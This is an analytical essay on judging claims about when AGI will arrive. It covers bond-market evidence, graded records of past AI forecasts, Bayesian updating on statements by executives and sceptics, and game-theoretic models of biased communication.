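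A trader who bets that AGI is near would profit as soon as other investors changed their minds, perhaps years before AGI. This answers the common objection that there is no point in winning a bet on the end of the world. But the trader's money has to last until then, and someone who correctly predicts AGI in 2032 could run out of money in 2028.

The theory also treats the economy as one typical person. If AI makes the owners of data centres rich while everyone else fears for their wages, workers may save more, which would push interest rates down. Many buyers of government bonds also have reasons unrelated to their views on growth. Pension funds buy them to match their obligations, and central banks buy them as reserves. By 2025 the 30-year rate had risen to roughly 2.5% above inflation, but government deficits could explain that as well as AI could.

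Investors can also fail to consider something in time. US shares reached a record high on February 19, 2020, when Covid-19 had already spread to several countries, then fell by about a third over the next five weeks.

In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi looked at how US bond yields moved around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024, rather than at whether interest rates were high. If a release made investors expect AGI sooner, long-term yields should have risen. On average they fell, with the largest drops in long-term bonds, and stayed lower for weeks. In the paper's economic model, this means that investors came to expect slower consumption growth, or thought extreme outcomes such as extinction or unlimited abundance had become less likely.

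The study covers a limited number of major releases, and other economic news arrived in the same weeks. Yields also respond to how a model compares with what investors expected, so they could fall after an impressive release if investors had hoped for an even better one. The releases all came before the models that led Huang and Brockman to say that AGI had arrived. The study is evidence that bond investors didn't move towards expecting AGI in 2023 and 2024, but it is much weaker evidence of what they believe now.

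## Checking what each kind of speaker predicted before

People who stake money on a forecast show that they believe it, but sincere people can be wrong every time. To find out whether someone tends to be right, we have to check their past predictions. Two scorecards available in the autumn of 2026 seemed to contradict each other. Todd concluded that almost everyone had expected too little of AI. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that grades famous predictions, counted only one in five as a hit. The two graders chose different predictions and had different rules for what counts as right.

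### Rules for a fair score

Someone who looks up old predictions already knows what happened, so they can easily pick the ones that make a forecaster look brilliant or foolish. Collecting predictions before the outcome is known is safer. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes a survey that did this. Between November 30, 2024 and January 20, 2025, 421 respondents predicted how far AI would get by the end of 2025, and they could not quietly drop a bad answer afterwards.

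The grader also has to decide what an ambiguous prediction meant. In March 2025 Dario Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of the code in three to six months, but he didn't make clear whose code he meant. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) interprets this as the world's code, and on that reading he was wrong. If he meant Anthropic's code, he was closer, since by May 2026, 14 months after he spoke, Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's new code. *2025 in AI predictions*, a forum post that grades forecasts about that year, rates the prediction "probably wrong" and adds that the true figure could be pretty high.

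A grader also needs a rule for near misses, because a forecast that comes true a month late is far more useful than one that comes true 20 years late. The rule can allow a margin, say a quarter of the time predicted, but the grader should choose it before looking at the results. In *Everything Daniel Has Said About AI Since 2016, Graded by His AI*, Miessler had his AI assistant grade his past predictions. The first version had ten grades, and readers pointed out that seven of them were kinds of "right". He now uses five, and a prediction that is still open gets no credit.

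Forecasts about what AI can do also need separating from forecasts about business and jobs. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. AI Forecast Ledger counts this as a miss because the number of radiologists in the United States rose from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023. That is a fair test of the job forecast, but not of the software forecast, which matters more for predicting when AGI will arrive. Hospitals might keep hiring radiologists even if software read scans better than they did. Hinton was probably wrong about the software as well, at least by 2021.

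### Todd's results

Todd compared forecasts from the previous 18 months with what had happened by October 2026. Many came from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, which he joined in August 2025, so they were on record before the results came in. He was more bullish than most of the panel but still underestimated progress on the two hardest tests.

| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
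| FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% at the end of 2025 |
| Longest software task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Passed in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
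| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, at the current rate | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

AI experts were also too slow, but by less than the superforecasters and the public, while company leaders were a little too fast.

Todd gives two reasons for his errors. AI had started improving faster in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether that would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread test scores. On a steady trend, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%, because both double the score. AI can therefore quickly come to do well on a test where it now scores close to zero.

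Bullish forecasters have so far predicted AI's capabilities more accurately than its economic effects. Todd expected leading AI companies to have $225 billion in yearly revenue by the end of 2026, which now looks too high, and AI Forecast Ledger relays a report that OpenAI's revenue was $20 billion below projections. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

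Superforecasters also did worse than experts on AI in an older tournament. In 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters made predictions about AI, climate, weapons and disease. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the 38 questions that have since been settled. Four were about AI test results, and on average superforecasters had given the actual outcomes a 9.7% chance, while experts had given them 24.6%. AI also reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

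But the same superforecasters beat the experts on green hydrogen. They expected it to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the experts expected $3.50. The actual price was $7.50. The superforecasters expected less change than the experts did in both fields, which made them more accurate on hydrogen and less accurate on AI. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

The several hundred people in the survey that Dean and Lifland describe are an exception to Todd's "almost everyone", because their forecasts for 2025 were roughly right. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median respondent expected the best FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 to be 40%, and it was 40.7%. On a test of simple computer tasks they expected 60% and the result was 72.6%, while on a cybersecurity test they were 20 points too low. They were too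 optimistic about SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software, where they expected 88% and the best model got 81%. However, they were forecasting only a year ahead, and some answered after OpenAI had announced a model that raised the FrontierMath record from 2% to 24%.

### Mathematics: a forecast of 2054

The largest error was about mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers answered a survey question about when AI would solve an unsolved problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions with a $1 million prize for each. Todd reports that their median answer was about 2054.

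OpenAI announced a solution to Navier–Stokes, one of the seven, in September 2026. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI says it cracked Navier-Stokes, one of math's grand challenges*, raises "troubling questions" about how the company did it, but those questions do little to support a forecast of 2054. By October, Todd writes, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven, made with AI, followed in November.

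The delay factor is the time a predicted event took divided by the time predicted, so a forecast that came true exactly on time has a factor of 1. The researchers expected to wait nearly 30 years and waited less than two, a factor of about 0.06. A median of 2054 leaves half the probability for earlier dates, so they hadn't ruled out 2026, but they can't have thought it likely.

Other forecasters came closer. Murphy and colleagues report that in 2025 the institute's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, one of the problems by 2040. The most optimistic quarter of the experts said 81% and the least optimistic quarter 30%, according to Wladawsky-Berger (2025). The median forecast on Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) was December 2035 as of mid-2026, though only 17 people had answered. To count, the AI must also have worked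 independently and a journal must have published the proof after peer review, so the question could stay open long after a correct proof exists. Todd had given a 7% chance of a solution by December 2027.

In January 2025 Demis Hassabis said that DeepMind and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, perhaps within "a year or year and a half". In their written reasons, panellists with high forecasts often cited this as strong evidence, while those with low forecasts mostly ignored it or dismissed company pronouncements in general. OpenAI announced its solution 20 months after Hassabis spoke. If a solution by any company counts, the delay factor was between 1.1 and 1.7, and the panellists who dismissed his statement would have forecast better had they believed it.

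Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google who invests in technology companies, also predicted rapid progress in mathematics in July 2025. Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". Schmidt's forecast was right, even though he had more to gain from predicting rapid progress than Marcus did.

### Why six months can mean 18

Todd's rule is that company leaders' six-month forecasts take six to 18 months to come true, a delay factor of one to three. Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of code in three to six months fits this rule if he meant Anthropic's code. If Claude was still writing less than 90% of that code in May 2026, the delay factor was already more than 2.3, measured against the six-month end of his range.

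The range is a rule of thumb, and nobody seems to have collected company leaders' predictions before the outcomes were known and then checked them all. A grader who searches for them now will mostly find the ones that journalists repeated. There is also reason to expect leaders to do especially well at six-month forecasts, because they have often already seen early versions of the next model, so part of the forecast describes something that already exists. They don't have this advantage for events ten years away.

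### One hit in five

By August 15, 2026, AI Forecast Ledger had logged 12 forecasts, of which five were settled. The one hit came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who bet the AI researcher Paul Christiano that AI would win gold at the mathematical olympiad by 2025. The four misses were Hinton's forecast about radiologists, Amodei's about code, Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman's that AI agents would "join the workforce" that year, although Altman had said only that they might.

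Five forecasts are too few to show much. Even if half of all such predictions came true, a sample of five would contain at most one correct prediction about 19% of the time.

The choice of claims matters more. The site says it logs the "loudest" public predictions, which for AI are usually bold ones with early dates. Its list does include Yann LeCun's view that human-level AI is at least a decade away, but that can't be settled for years. It has no entry for the superforecasters who gave the olympiad gold a 2.3% chance. A list chosen this way will collect failed predictions of fast progress before failed predictions of slow progress, however quickly AI advances.

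Strict deadlines push in the same direction. Suppose a company leader says that six milestones will each arrive within six months, and they arrive after 6, 8, 10, 12, 15 and 18 months. All six fit Todd's rule, but a strict grader counts only one hit. A cautious forecaster who said "within five years" each time gets six out of six. Yet the leader's dates were off by five and a half months on average, and the cautious forecaster's by about four years.

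Something close to this happened with the Millennium problems. *2025 in AI predictions* quotes Aidan McLau, who gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve one in 2025. The post correctly marks this "False", though he was only too early by about eight months. The researchers who said 2054 were too late by 28 years, but a grader who asked only whether it happened by their date would count them as right.

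The two scorecards are compatible. Leaders whose predictions are always a bit too early will miss nearly every deadline and still have a better idea of what is coming than people who expect it decades later. Which scorecard to use depends on the decision. A company that planned to replace staff with AI agents in 2025 needed the deadline to be right, so the stricter scorecard is more useful to it. The size of the errors is more useful to someone who wants to know whether AGI is more likely in 2030 or 2050.

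The score may also change as more forecasts come due. The September 4, 2026 issue of AI Forecast Ledger listed 11 claims and still showed one hit in five, but it rated three of the open claims "on track", up from one three weeks earlier.

### AI 2027, graded by its authors

The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, contains many numerical predictions. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026), by two of the scenario's co-authors, avoids the hit-or-miss problem by comparing how fast each quantity moved with the pace the scenario predicted. Overall, progress ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. By July, with more data, their preliminary figure was about 75%. These figures correspond to delay factors of about 1.5 and 1.3, near the bottom of Todd's range.

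The individual results behind the total vary a lot. OpenAI's yearly revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion in the scenario. The scenario had the best SWE-bench Verified score rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best actual score was only 74.5%. OpenAI's market value reached $500 billion in October 2025, about four months after AI companies in the scenario reached that value.

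The result also depends on the method of averaging. The 65% is an average over categories of prediction. Averaging over individual predictions, which Lifland and Kokotajlo think is a worse method, gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. For the length of coding tasks, AI had progressed at 1.04 times the pace of their forecasting model's central path, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve they had published, which contained an error. They reported both numbers. A less honest grader could have reported only the higher number each time and claimed that the scenario was almost exactly on schedule.

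These two had an interest in the result because they were grading themselves, but they concluded that they had predicted too fast a pace, and they published their spreadsheet. A more important limitation is that the first grading covered 2025, when the scenario's events were still fairly ordinary. Its dramatic part, in which AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence, takes place in 2027. At 65% of the scenario's pace, that part would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The authors expected it later still, between mid-2028 and mid-2030, because they thought growth in computing power and staff would slow.

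### Luu's reviews of Zitron and Kurzweil

Ed Zitron, whose readers pay for attacks on the AI industry, has made many sceptical predictions. Luu asked ChatGPT for a list of them, without specifying right or wrong ones, and then read or skimmed the posts it linked to. He dropped predictions that ChatGPT had misread, that nobody could test, or that were almost bound to come true. He found that Zitron had been wrong in nearly every prediction that could be settled.

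Zitron said that Google's target of 500 million users for its Gemini chatbot was so unrealistic that the company's chief executive should have been fired. Gemini reached 750 million by the deadline. Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company" in November 2024, and its revenue grew by 22% both that year and the next. He also argued in 2024 that AI had reached its limit because chatbots' made-up answers were about as rare as they would ever be.

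Only the last of these is relevant to AGI. Meta could have collapsed while AI improved rapidly, and if OpenAI goes bankrupt in 2027, that won't show that AI has stopped improving.

The review has weaknesses, some of which Luu admits. The predictions came from a ChatGPT list, which isn't a random sample and may favour the ones people have mocked most. Luu graded alone and plainly can't stand Zitron's writing. He thinks it "almost certain" that his post contains several errors, and he has already corrected one, where he took a remark about GPT-4.5 to be about GPT-5. He also excluded a forecast that OpenAI would either collapse or raise a lot more money, on the grounds that a company losing money always does one or the other. That seems fair, although OpenAI did raise the money and a more literal grader would have counted the forecast as correct. Excluding it was also fair to Zitron, since a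 critic on Reddit had counted it as a failure.

Zitron's record doesn't represent all sceptics. Marcus predicted that no single AI system would do more than four of his ten tasks by the end of 2025, and *2025 in AI predictions* marks this prediction correct.

Luu also assessed an optimist, Ray Kurzweil, who has long predicted human-level AI by 2029. Kurzweil has claimed that 86% of his predictions were accurate. That figure counts 115 of 147 predictions as correct and another 12 as "essentially correct", meaning a year or two out. In *Futurist prediction methods and accuracy*, Luu checked the list that one widely read article had cited for the claim and found 7% of the predictions accurate.

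Near misses explain little of that difference, because Kurzweil would still have 78% without those 12. Most of it must come from disagreement about whether the predicted things happened at all. Graders can easily disagree about that when a prediction is vague or when one of them counts a laboratory demonstration as everyday use. Linch (2022) notes that other graders have been kinder to futurists than Luu. Both numbers therefore depend on a grader's judgement, and it is worth reading a few individual verdicts before quoting either.

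Luu took his futurists from a list on Wikipedia so that he couldn't pick easy targets. The other scores were also low, with 3% for the physicist Michio Kaku and 10% for Patrick Dixon. He chose the people with good records from memory, which is less fair. One of them, the economist Bryan Caplan, scored 100% by betting against other people's wild predictions, so his score shows skill at spotting those rather than at predicting when something new will happen.

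A poor overall record also doesn't show that a particular forecast is wrong. Kurzweil was badly wrong in 2001 when he predicted that by about 2011 medicine would be adding more than a year to people's remaining life expectancy every year. But in September 2026 AI Forecast Ledger rated his forecast that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029 as "on track".

### How much 18 fast months can show

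When progress is fast, people who predicted fast progress look good, whether they had sound reasons or always predict it. They would have looked foolish in a slower period. In August 2016, Ford promised that a self-driving car with no steering wheel would be carrying paying passengers by 2021. The car never arrived, and anyone who checked the predictions of self-driving industry leaders in 2021 would have concluded that executives can't be trusted with dates.

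AI researchers have a mixed forecasting record. In 2016, 352 of them predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones. By 2023, their forecasts had been too early for six and too late for six, and Asterisk judged them "just right" overall. Three years later, researchers from the same field were off by nearly three decades on mathematics.

The recent misses also aren't independent of one another, and a dozen misses with the same cause should count as one or two. Scores in mathematics and programming rose together, partly because developers got much better at training models to reason and to work as agents, and better models also brought in more revenue. Suppose that in early 2025 there was a 30% chance of this training working so well. Careful forecasters who expected slower progress would have had a 70% chance of being right, but when the training did work so well, they missed on almost everything.

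Even so, superforecasters underestimated AI progress in both the 2022 tournament and the later panel, so the error was not limited to one year. It seems reasonable to give their forecasts of AI capabilities over the next year or two less weight than usual, and to give company leaders' forecasts more weight than their incentives alone would suggest. It is much less clear that this extends to distant events, because the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation in the 2022 tournament between people's short-term accuracy and their views on long-term risks.

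Few forecasts of AGI itself can be scored yet. Those whose dates have passed were the boldest, and they failed. Musk's was one, and another came from the programmer Victor Taelin, who offered to bet up to $100,000 that his company would have AGI by the end of 2025. He defined AGI as an algorithm that could prove theorems as well as he could, which is much narrower than most definitions. It is too early to tell whether forecasts of 2030 or 2050 are more accurate.

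A more important forecast can soon be checked. In March 2025 Anthropic told the White House that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, with intellectual abilities matching or exceeding those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* calls this the only official AGI timeline from any AI company and explains why its author doubts it. AI's results in mathematics would satisfy part of the definition, but Anthropic also named biology and engineering. Deciding now what would count in those fields would make it easier to grade the forecast fairly.

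The 2022 tournament's question about AGI was whether Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, would say by 2030 that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

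## Calculating how far a claim should move a timeline belief

People's motives and past forecasts suggest roughly how much to trust them. To turn that into a probability, a reader can use Bayes' rule, which is simplest when written with odds:

odds after the statement = odds before the statement × likelihood ratio

The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. The probability that it happens equals the odds divided by one plus the odds.

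Suppose a reader thinks there is a 40% chance of AGI by the end of 2029. The odds are 0.40 divided by 0.60, or 0.67. The probabilities in this example are illustrative, and someone else could sensibly start at 10% or 70%. But the starting probability has to be the reader's belief before hearing the statement. Anyone who reached 40% by listening to AI executives has already counted what executives say and shouldn't count it again.

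### An executive and a sceptic

Suppose an AI executive says that AGI will arrive "within three years". The reader thinks he would say this with probability 0.95 if it were true and, because he has investors to please, with probability 0.80 if it were false. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 divided by 0.80, or 1.19. The reader's odds therefore rise from 0.67 to 0.79, which moves the probability from 40% to about 44%.

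The same calculation works for a professional sceptic's claims. The table shows what each speaker might say and where it would move a reader who starts at 40%.

| Speaker and statement | Probability if AGI arrives by 2029 | Probability if it doesn't | Likelihood ratio | 40% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive says AGI is near | 0.95 | 0.80 | 1.19 | 44% |
| Executive says it isn't | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 14% |
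| Sceptic says it isn't near | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 37% |
| Sceptic concedes that it is | 0.15 | 0.05 | 3 | 67% |

When both speakers say what everyone expects of them, their claims nearly cancel out and leave the reader at 41%. An unexpected claim from either speaker would move the reader's estimate far more.

A reader can quickly check whether a reaction to an interview is too strong by calculating how likely the statement was beforehand. Before the executive spoke, the reader's chance of hearing "within three years" was 0.40 × 0.95 + 0.60 × 0.80, or 86%. A statement the reader was 86% sure of hearing can't raise a 40% belief above 0.40 / 0.86, or 47%, however honest the executive is. A reader who moves from 40% to 60% after such an interview either was less sure of hearing the statement or has made a mistake.

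The hardest input to estimate is how likely the speaker would be to make the claim if it were false. The speaker's past statements can help with this estimate. If an executive has said "within three years" every year for a decade, that probability is close to 1, and the newest statement should barely change a reader's belief. Demis Hassabis, by contrast, reportedly said in 2018 that AGI was nowhere close, so a reader might lower the estimate for him from 0.80 to 0.60. His claim would then raise a 40% belief to 51%. With an estimate of 0.90, it would raise that belief only to 41%.

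The ratio of 3 for a sceptic's concession applies only while the sceptic still has a reason to deny that AGI is near. A sceptic who has just joined an AI company has an executive's incentives, so the executive's probabilities apply instead.

### Why five executives aren't five witnesses

If five executives all say "within three years", multiplying the odds by 1.19 five times is correct only if each claim is independent evidence. It would take the reader from 40% to 61%.

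Multiplying is correct only if the executives' claims are independent once we know whether AGI will arrive by 2029, meaning that hearing one of them doesn't help us predict the others. Under that assumption, if AGI won't arrive by then, the chance that all five say it will is 0.80⁵, or 33%. The 61% therefore assumes that in two out of three such cases, at least one executive would not have said so.

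That is hard to believe, because if investors reward early dates, they reward all five companies for them. The executives also see the same test results, hire one another's researchers and read one another's interviews, so even their honest mistakes will tend to be the same. In the extreme case, where the other four would always agree with the first, their claims add no evidence and the reader should stay at 44%.

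A more realistic assumption is somewhere in between. Suppose there is a 75% chance that the five speak as a block and a 25% chance that each decides alone. The probability that all five say AGI is near is then

- 0.75 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.95⁵ = 0.91 if AGI arrives by 2029
- 0.75 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.80⁵ = 0.68 if it doesn't.

The ratio is 1.33, which moves 40% to 47%. Together the five are worth about 1.7 independent executives.

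Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, studied this problem for sources that give numerical estimates with correlated errors. They found that a group of dependent sources provides only as much information as a smaller number of independent ones, and that the information added by each extra source can fall rapidly. In the example here, adding speakers can even reduce the total. If 50 executives all said AGI was near, the same formula would give 45%, less than it gives for five. Fifty people who decided independently would hardly ever be unanimous, so their unanimity suggests that they are speaking as a block. *Combining Overlapping Information*, a study of experts who share some of their evidence, also reports surprising results from this kind of dependence.

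The same correction applies to sceptics who share an audience and rely on the same few arguments. Five of them would lower a 40% probability to 28% if treated as independent, but only to 36% under the 75% assumption.

Agreement between two speakers with opposite motives is more useful. If an executive and a professional sceptic both say AGI is near, a 40% belief that it is near rises to 70%. If both rely on the same published test results, 70% is still slightly too high, but their incentives can't easily explain the agreement.

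### How much a biased speaker can convey

The 0.95 and 0.80 are guesses about how an executive behaves. Another approach, from game theory, is to work out how much anyone could learn from a speaker whose bias is known. The standard result is in Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982).

In the simplest version of their model, the speaker knows a number *m* between 0 and 1, and the listener knows only that every value is equally likely. The speaker sends a message, and the listener then chooses a number *y*. The listener's payoff is −(y − m)², so the listener wants *y* to equal *m*. The speaker's payoff is −(y − m − b)², so the speaker wants *y* to equal *m* + *b*, where *b* is the speaker's bias.

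To apply this to AGI, let 0 mean that AGI is 20 years away and 1 mean that it is arriving now. A bias of 1/20 is then one year. Suppose the speaker is a company leader who always wants the public to believe that AGI will arrive one year earlier than it really will.

Such a leader can't credibly announce an exact date. If listeners believed him, he would name a date a year too early. They would learn to add a year, and he would then have a reason to take off another. Crawford and Sobel proved that a speaker in this position can, in effect, credibly report only which of several intervals contains the truth.

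To find the intervals, start with the listener, whose best response to hearing an interval is to choose its midpoint. A speaker exactly on the border between two intervals must like both midpoints equally, or he would shift the border by sending the other message. Dickhaut, Kaplan and Mukherji (1992), in an article also called *Strategic Information Transmission*, turn this condition into a rule for the borders:

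aᵢ₊₁ = 2aᵢ − aᵢ₋₁ + 4b

The rule makes each interval longer than the previous one by 4b. If there are N intervals and the first has length L, their lengths add up to NL + 2N(N − 1)b, which must equal 1. Since L has to be positive, N intervals are possible only if

2N(N − 1)b < 1

With b = 1/20, the left side is 0.6 for three intervals and 1.2 for four, so there can be at most three distinct messages. The first interval has length (1 − 0.6)/3, or about 0.13, and the cut-offs are about 0.13 and 0.47.

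The leader can say "late" (more than 17.3 years away), "middle" (10.7 to 17.3 years) or "soon" (less than 10.7 years). A leader who knows that AGI is two years away and one who knows it is ten years away both say "soon", although each wants to mislead the public by only a year. "Late" is the most precise message because a leader with this bias has the least reason to send it falsely.

The intervals are reversed for a sceptic who wants AGI to sound a year further away than it is. His vaguest message covers 9.3 to 20 years, and his most precise one covers 0 to 2.7 years.

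The number of possible messages falls quickly as the bias grows:

| Bias on the 20-year scale | b | Most messages that survive |
|---|---|---|
| About three weeks | 0.003 | 13 |
| One year | 0.05 | 3 |
| Two years | 0.1 | 2 |
| Five years | 0.25 | 1, which conveys nothing |

Even three rough messages from the leader reduce the listener's typical error (the root mean square) from 5.8 years to 2.5 years.

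But three is the maximum, and the listener may learn less. Sobel points out in *Signaling Games* (2007) that there is always a "babbling" outcome in which talk conveys nothing, even when the two sides want exactly the same thing. If the public ignores every forecast, leaders have no reason to make their forecasts informative, and the public is then right to ignore them.

### Where AGI claims differ from the model

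The model assumes that the speaker knows when AGI will arrive, but nobody does. A company leader's message can be no more informative than the leader's own guess, so in this respect the model gives leaders' messages too much weight.

It also assumes that the listener knows the size and direction of the bias. Readers know neither for certain, since a company may want to give investors a near date and voters a calmer story. A leader who sincerely believes a date that suits the company isn't choosing messages strategically, and a date as precise as "October 2029" could still be wrong by a decade.

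The model gives speakers no reason to avoid lying, but most people dislike lying and some are punished for it. Navin Kartik added these deterrents in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*. Speakers in his version exaggerate, and listeners can partly undo the exaggeration because they expect it. However, speakers with the most extreme news all send the same message. In AGI forecasting, this would mean a listener can learn something from "eight years" or "12 years" but can't tell how soon someone who says "very soon" expects AGI.

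Companies can also prove some of what they say. Sobel gives the example of a pianist, who can play a piece to show that she is at least that good but can't prove that she is no better, because she might be holding back. Similarly, an AI company can show that a model has a certain ability by letting outsiders test it. When speakers can prove good news, the best performers do so, which gives the next best a reason to follow, and listeners conclude that anyone who stays silent has little to show. A company that says its internal model is close to AGI but lets nobody test it should make readers a little suspicious, though it may be keeping the model private for security or commercial reasons.

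Sobel describes work by Chakraborty and Harbaugh, who found conditions under which a biased speaker can credibly rank two quantities but can't credibly give a value for either. A leader who wants every milestone to sound close gains little by lying about which one comes first. So the claim that AI will automate programming before laboratory biology may deserve more trust than a date for either.

The model is therefore a poor source of exact cut-offs for AGI claims, but it gives a good reason not to make much of the difference between "two years" and "four years" when the claim comes from someone with a stake in the matter, since both may just mean "soon".

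### Stretching "two to three years"

Multiplying a claimed wait by the delay factor gives a rough idea of how long the wait might be. With Todd's factor of one to three for company leaders, Hassabis's "two to three years" becomes two to nine years, or October 2028 to October 2035 if counted from October 2026.

The same calculation can give a date outside the speaker's own margin of error. Forethought quotes Dario Amodei as saying in February 2025 that AI systems might amount to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" by 2026 or 2027, and "almost certainly no later than 2030". Tripling the time from then to the end of 2027 gives autumn 2033, well after his 2030 limit.

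There are reasons to distrust the factor over such long periods. Todd measured it on short-range milestones, many of which needed only more of what developers were already doing, but three years of progress towards AGI may include steps that nobody knows how to take yet. The factor also leaves out forecasts that haven't come true, because their delays haven't ended. For example, Ford promised in 2016 to have a driverless car by 2021, and by 2026 the delay factor for that forecast was at least two and still rising.

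These problems would make nine years too short, but two years could also be too long. Todd's 18 months included forecasts that came true early. Even *AI 2027* predicted that the largest AI company would be earning only $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. So "two to nine years" is a reasonable range for widening a company leader's forecast, but AGI could easily arrive outside it.

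Hassabis's forecast window also moved earlier between June and October 2026, whereas someone who keeps postponing AGI would have named a later one. 澎湃新闻 attributes the change partly to Isomorphic Labs, the drug company he also runs, which raised $2.1 billion in May. The company planned to apply for its first human trial by the end of 2026, so its drugs were still unproven. Even success with drugs would be only narrow evidence about AGI. He also has to reassure Isomorphic's investors, as well as Google. The change deserves some weight, but less than if someone with nothing at stake had made it.

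### Combining the statements of late 2026

Between the end of August and late November 2026, Jensen Huang, Greg Brockman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg all said that AGI was near or already here. They meant different things by AGI, so the calculation counts each claim only as "near".

Yann LeCun's November statement about training on text alone falls on the other side. It doesn't strictly rule out AGI by 2029, but the calculation treats it as a full denial, which favours the sceptics.

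To get a spread of dates, the reader needs more than two possibilities, and Bayes' rule still works. The reader multiplies each period's starting probability by the chance of hearing the statement if AGI arrives in that period, then divides each product by the sum of the products so that the results add up to 100%.

| When AGI arrives | Starting belief | Chance that one executive says AGI is near |
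|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2029 | 40% | 0.95 |
| 2030 to 2035 | 24% | 0.90 |
| 2036 to 2050 | 20% | 0.80 |
| After 2050, or never | 16% | 0.65 |

The last three chances average 0.80 when weighted by the starting beliefs, which matches the earlier example. The 0.90 comes from the delay factor. If leaders often say "two to three years" about things that take up to nine years, they are nearly as likely to say it when AGI will arrive in 2034 as when it will arrive in 2029.

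As before, the five executives have a 75% chance of speaking as a block. LeCun has an 85% chance of denying that AGI is near if it arrives by the end of 2029, and a 95% chance if it arrives later. The next table shows the chance of AGI by each date, before and after hearing all six people. It also includes a second reader, who starts from the estimates of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. The panel's answers imply about a 40% chance by 2050, and the second reader's starting figures for 2029 and 2035 are guesses that fit the panel's other answers.

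| Reader | By end of 2029 | By end of 2035 | By end of 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts at 40%: before | 40% | 64% | 84% |
| Starts at 40%: after | 44% | 70% | 89% |
| Starts from the panel: before | 5% | 14% | 40% |
| Starts from the panel: after | 7% | 19% | 49% |
| Starts from the average of the two: before | 23% | 39% | 62% |
| Starts from the average of the two: after | 27% | 47% | 71% |

For the reader who starts at 40%, the claims of six famous people moved the median date about a year earlier, from mid-2032 to the spring of 2031. The claims made both readers expect AGI sooner but left them about 20 years apart. Part of that gap comes from the panel's stricter definition and earlier survey date. The rest comes from what each reader believed about AI before hearing the claims. Improving that starting belief by looking at surveys and trends in what AI can do will usually matter more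 than spending time on another interview.

Some inputs matter more than others. For the reader who starts at 40%:

- Treating the five executives as independent would raise the chance by 2029 from 44% to 55%, and the chance by 2035 from 70% to 83%.
- Leaving LeCun out would raise the chance by 2029 to 47%.
- If a committed sceptic had conceded that AGI was near, in place of LeCun's denial, the chance by 2029 would be 72%.
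- If the delay factor doesn't carry over to AGI, so that executives are equally likely to say "near" whenever it arrives after 2029, the chance by 2035 would be 67%.

The biggest change comes from the concession, which hasn't happened. The next biggest comes from treating the executives as independent, which is a mistake.

A reader who can't choose between the two starting points can average them. Toby Ord suggests something similar in the Forethought essay, saying one could do a lot worse than mix the forecasts of Daniel Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil. The averaged figures give a median date of late 2037. Ord's own median is 2038, with an 80% range from three to 100 years away. His milestone, however, is AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. The two medians are close partly by luck, since different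 illustrative inputs could have moved the averaged one by years.

The averaged reader can give a probability for each period instead of a single year: 27% that AGI arrives by the end of 2029, 20% between 2030 and 2035, 23% between 2036 and 2050, and 29% later or never.

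## Mistakes made when discounting for motive

Someone who assumes that an executive would say "AGI is near" 80% of the time even if it weren't has already allowed for the executive's motive. But people can easily set that figure too low or too high, and studies of investors, advisers and patients show some of the mistakes they make.

### Taking interested advice at face value

Stock analysts have incentives similar to a company leader's. Their employers earn commission when clients trade, and advice to buy brings in more trades than advice to sell, because most people can sell only shares they already own. Some analysts also work for a bank that underwrites the company they cover, which means it arranges the sale of the company's shares. These "affiliated" analysts have even more reason to rate the company favorably.

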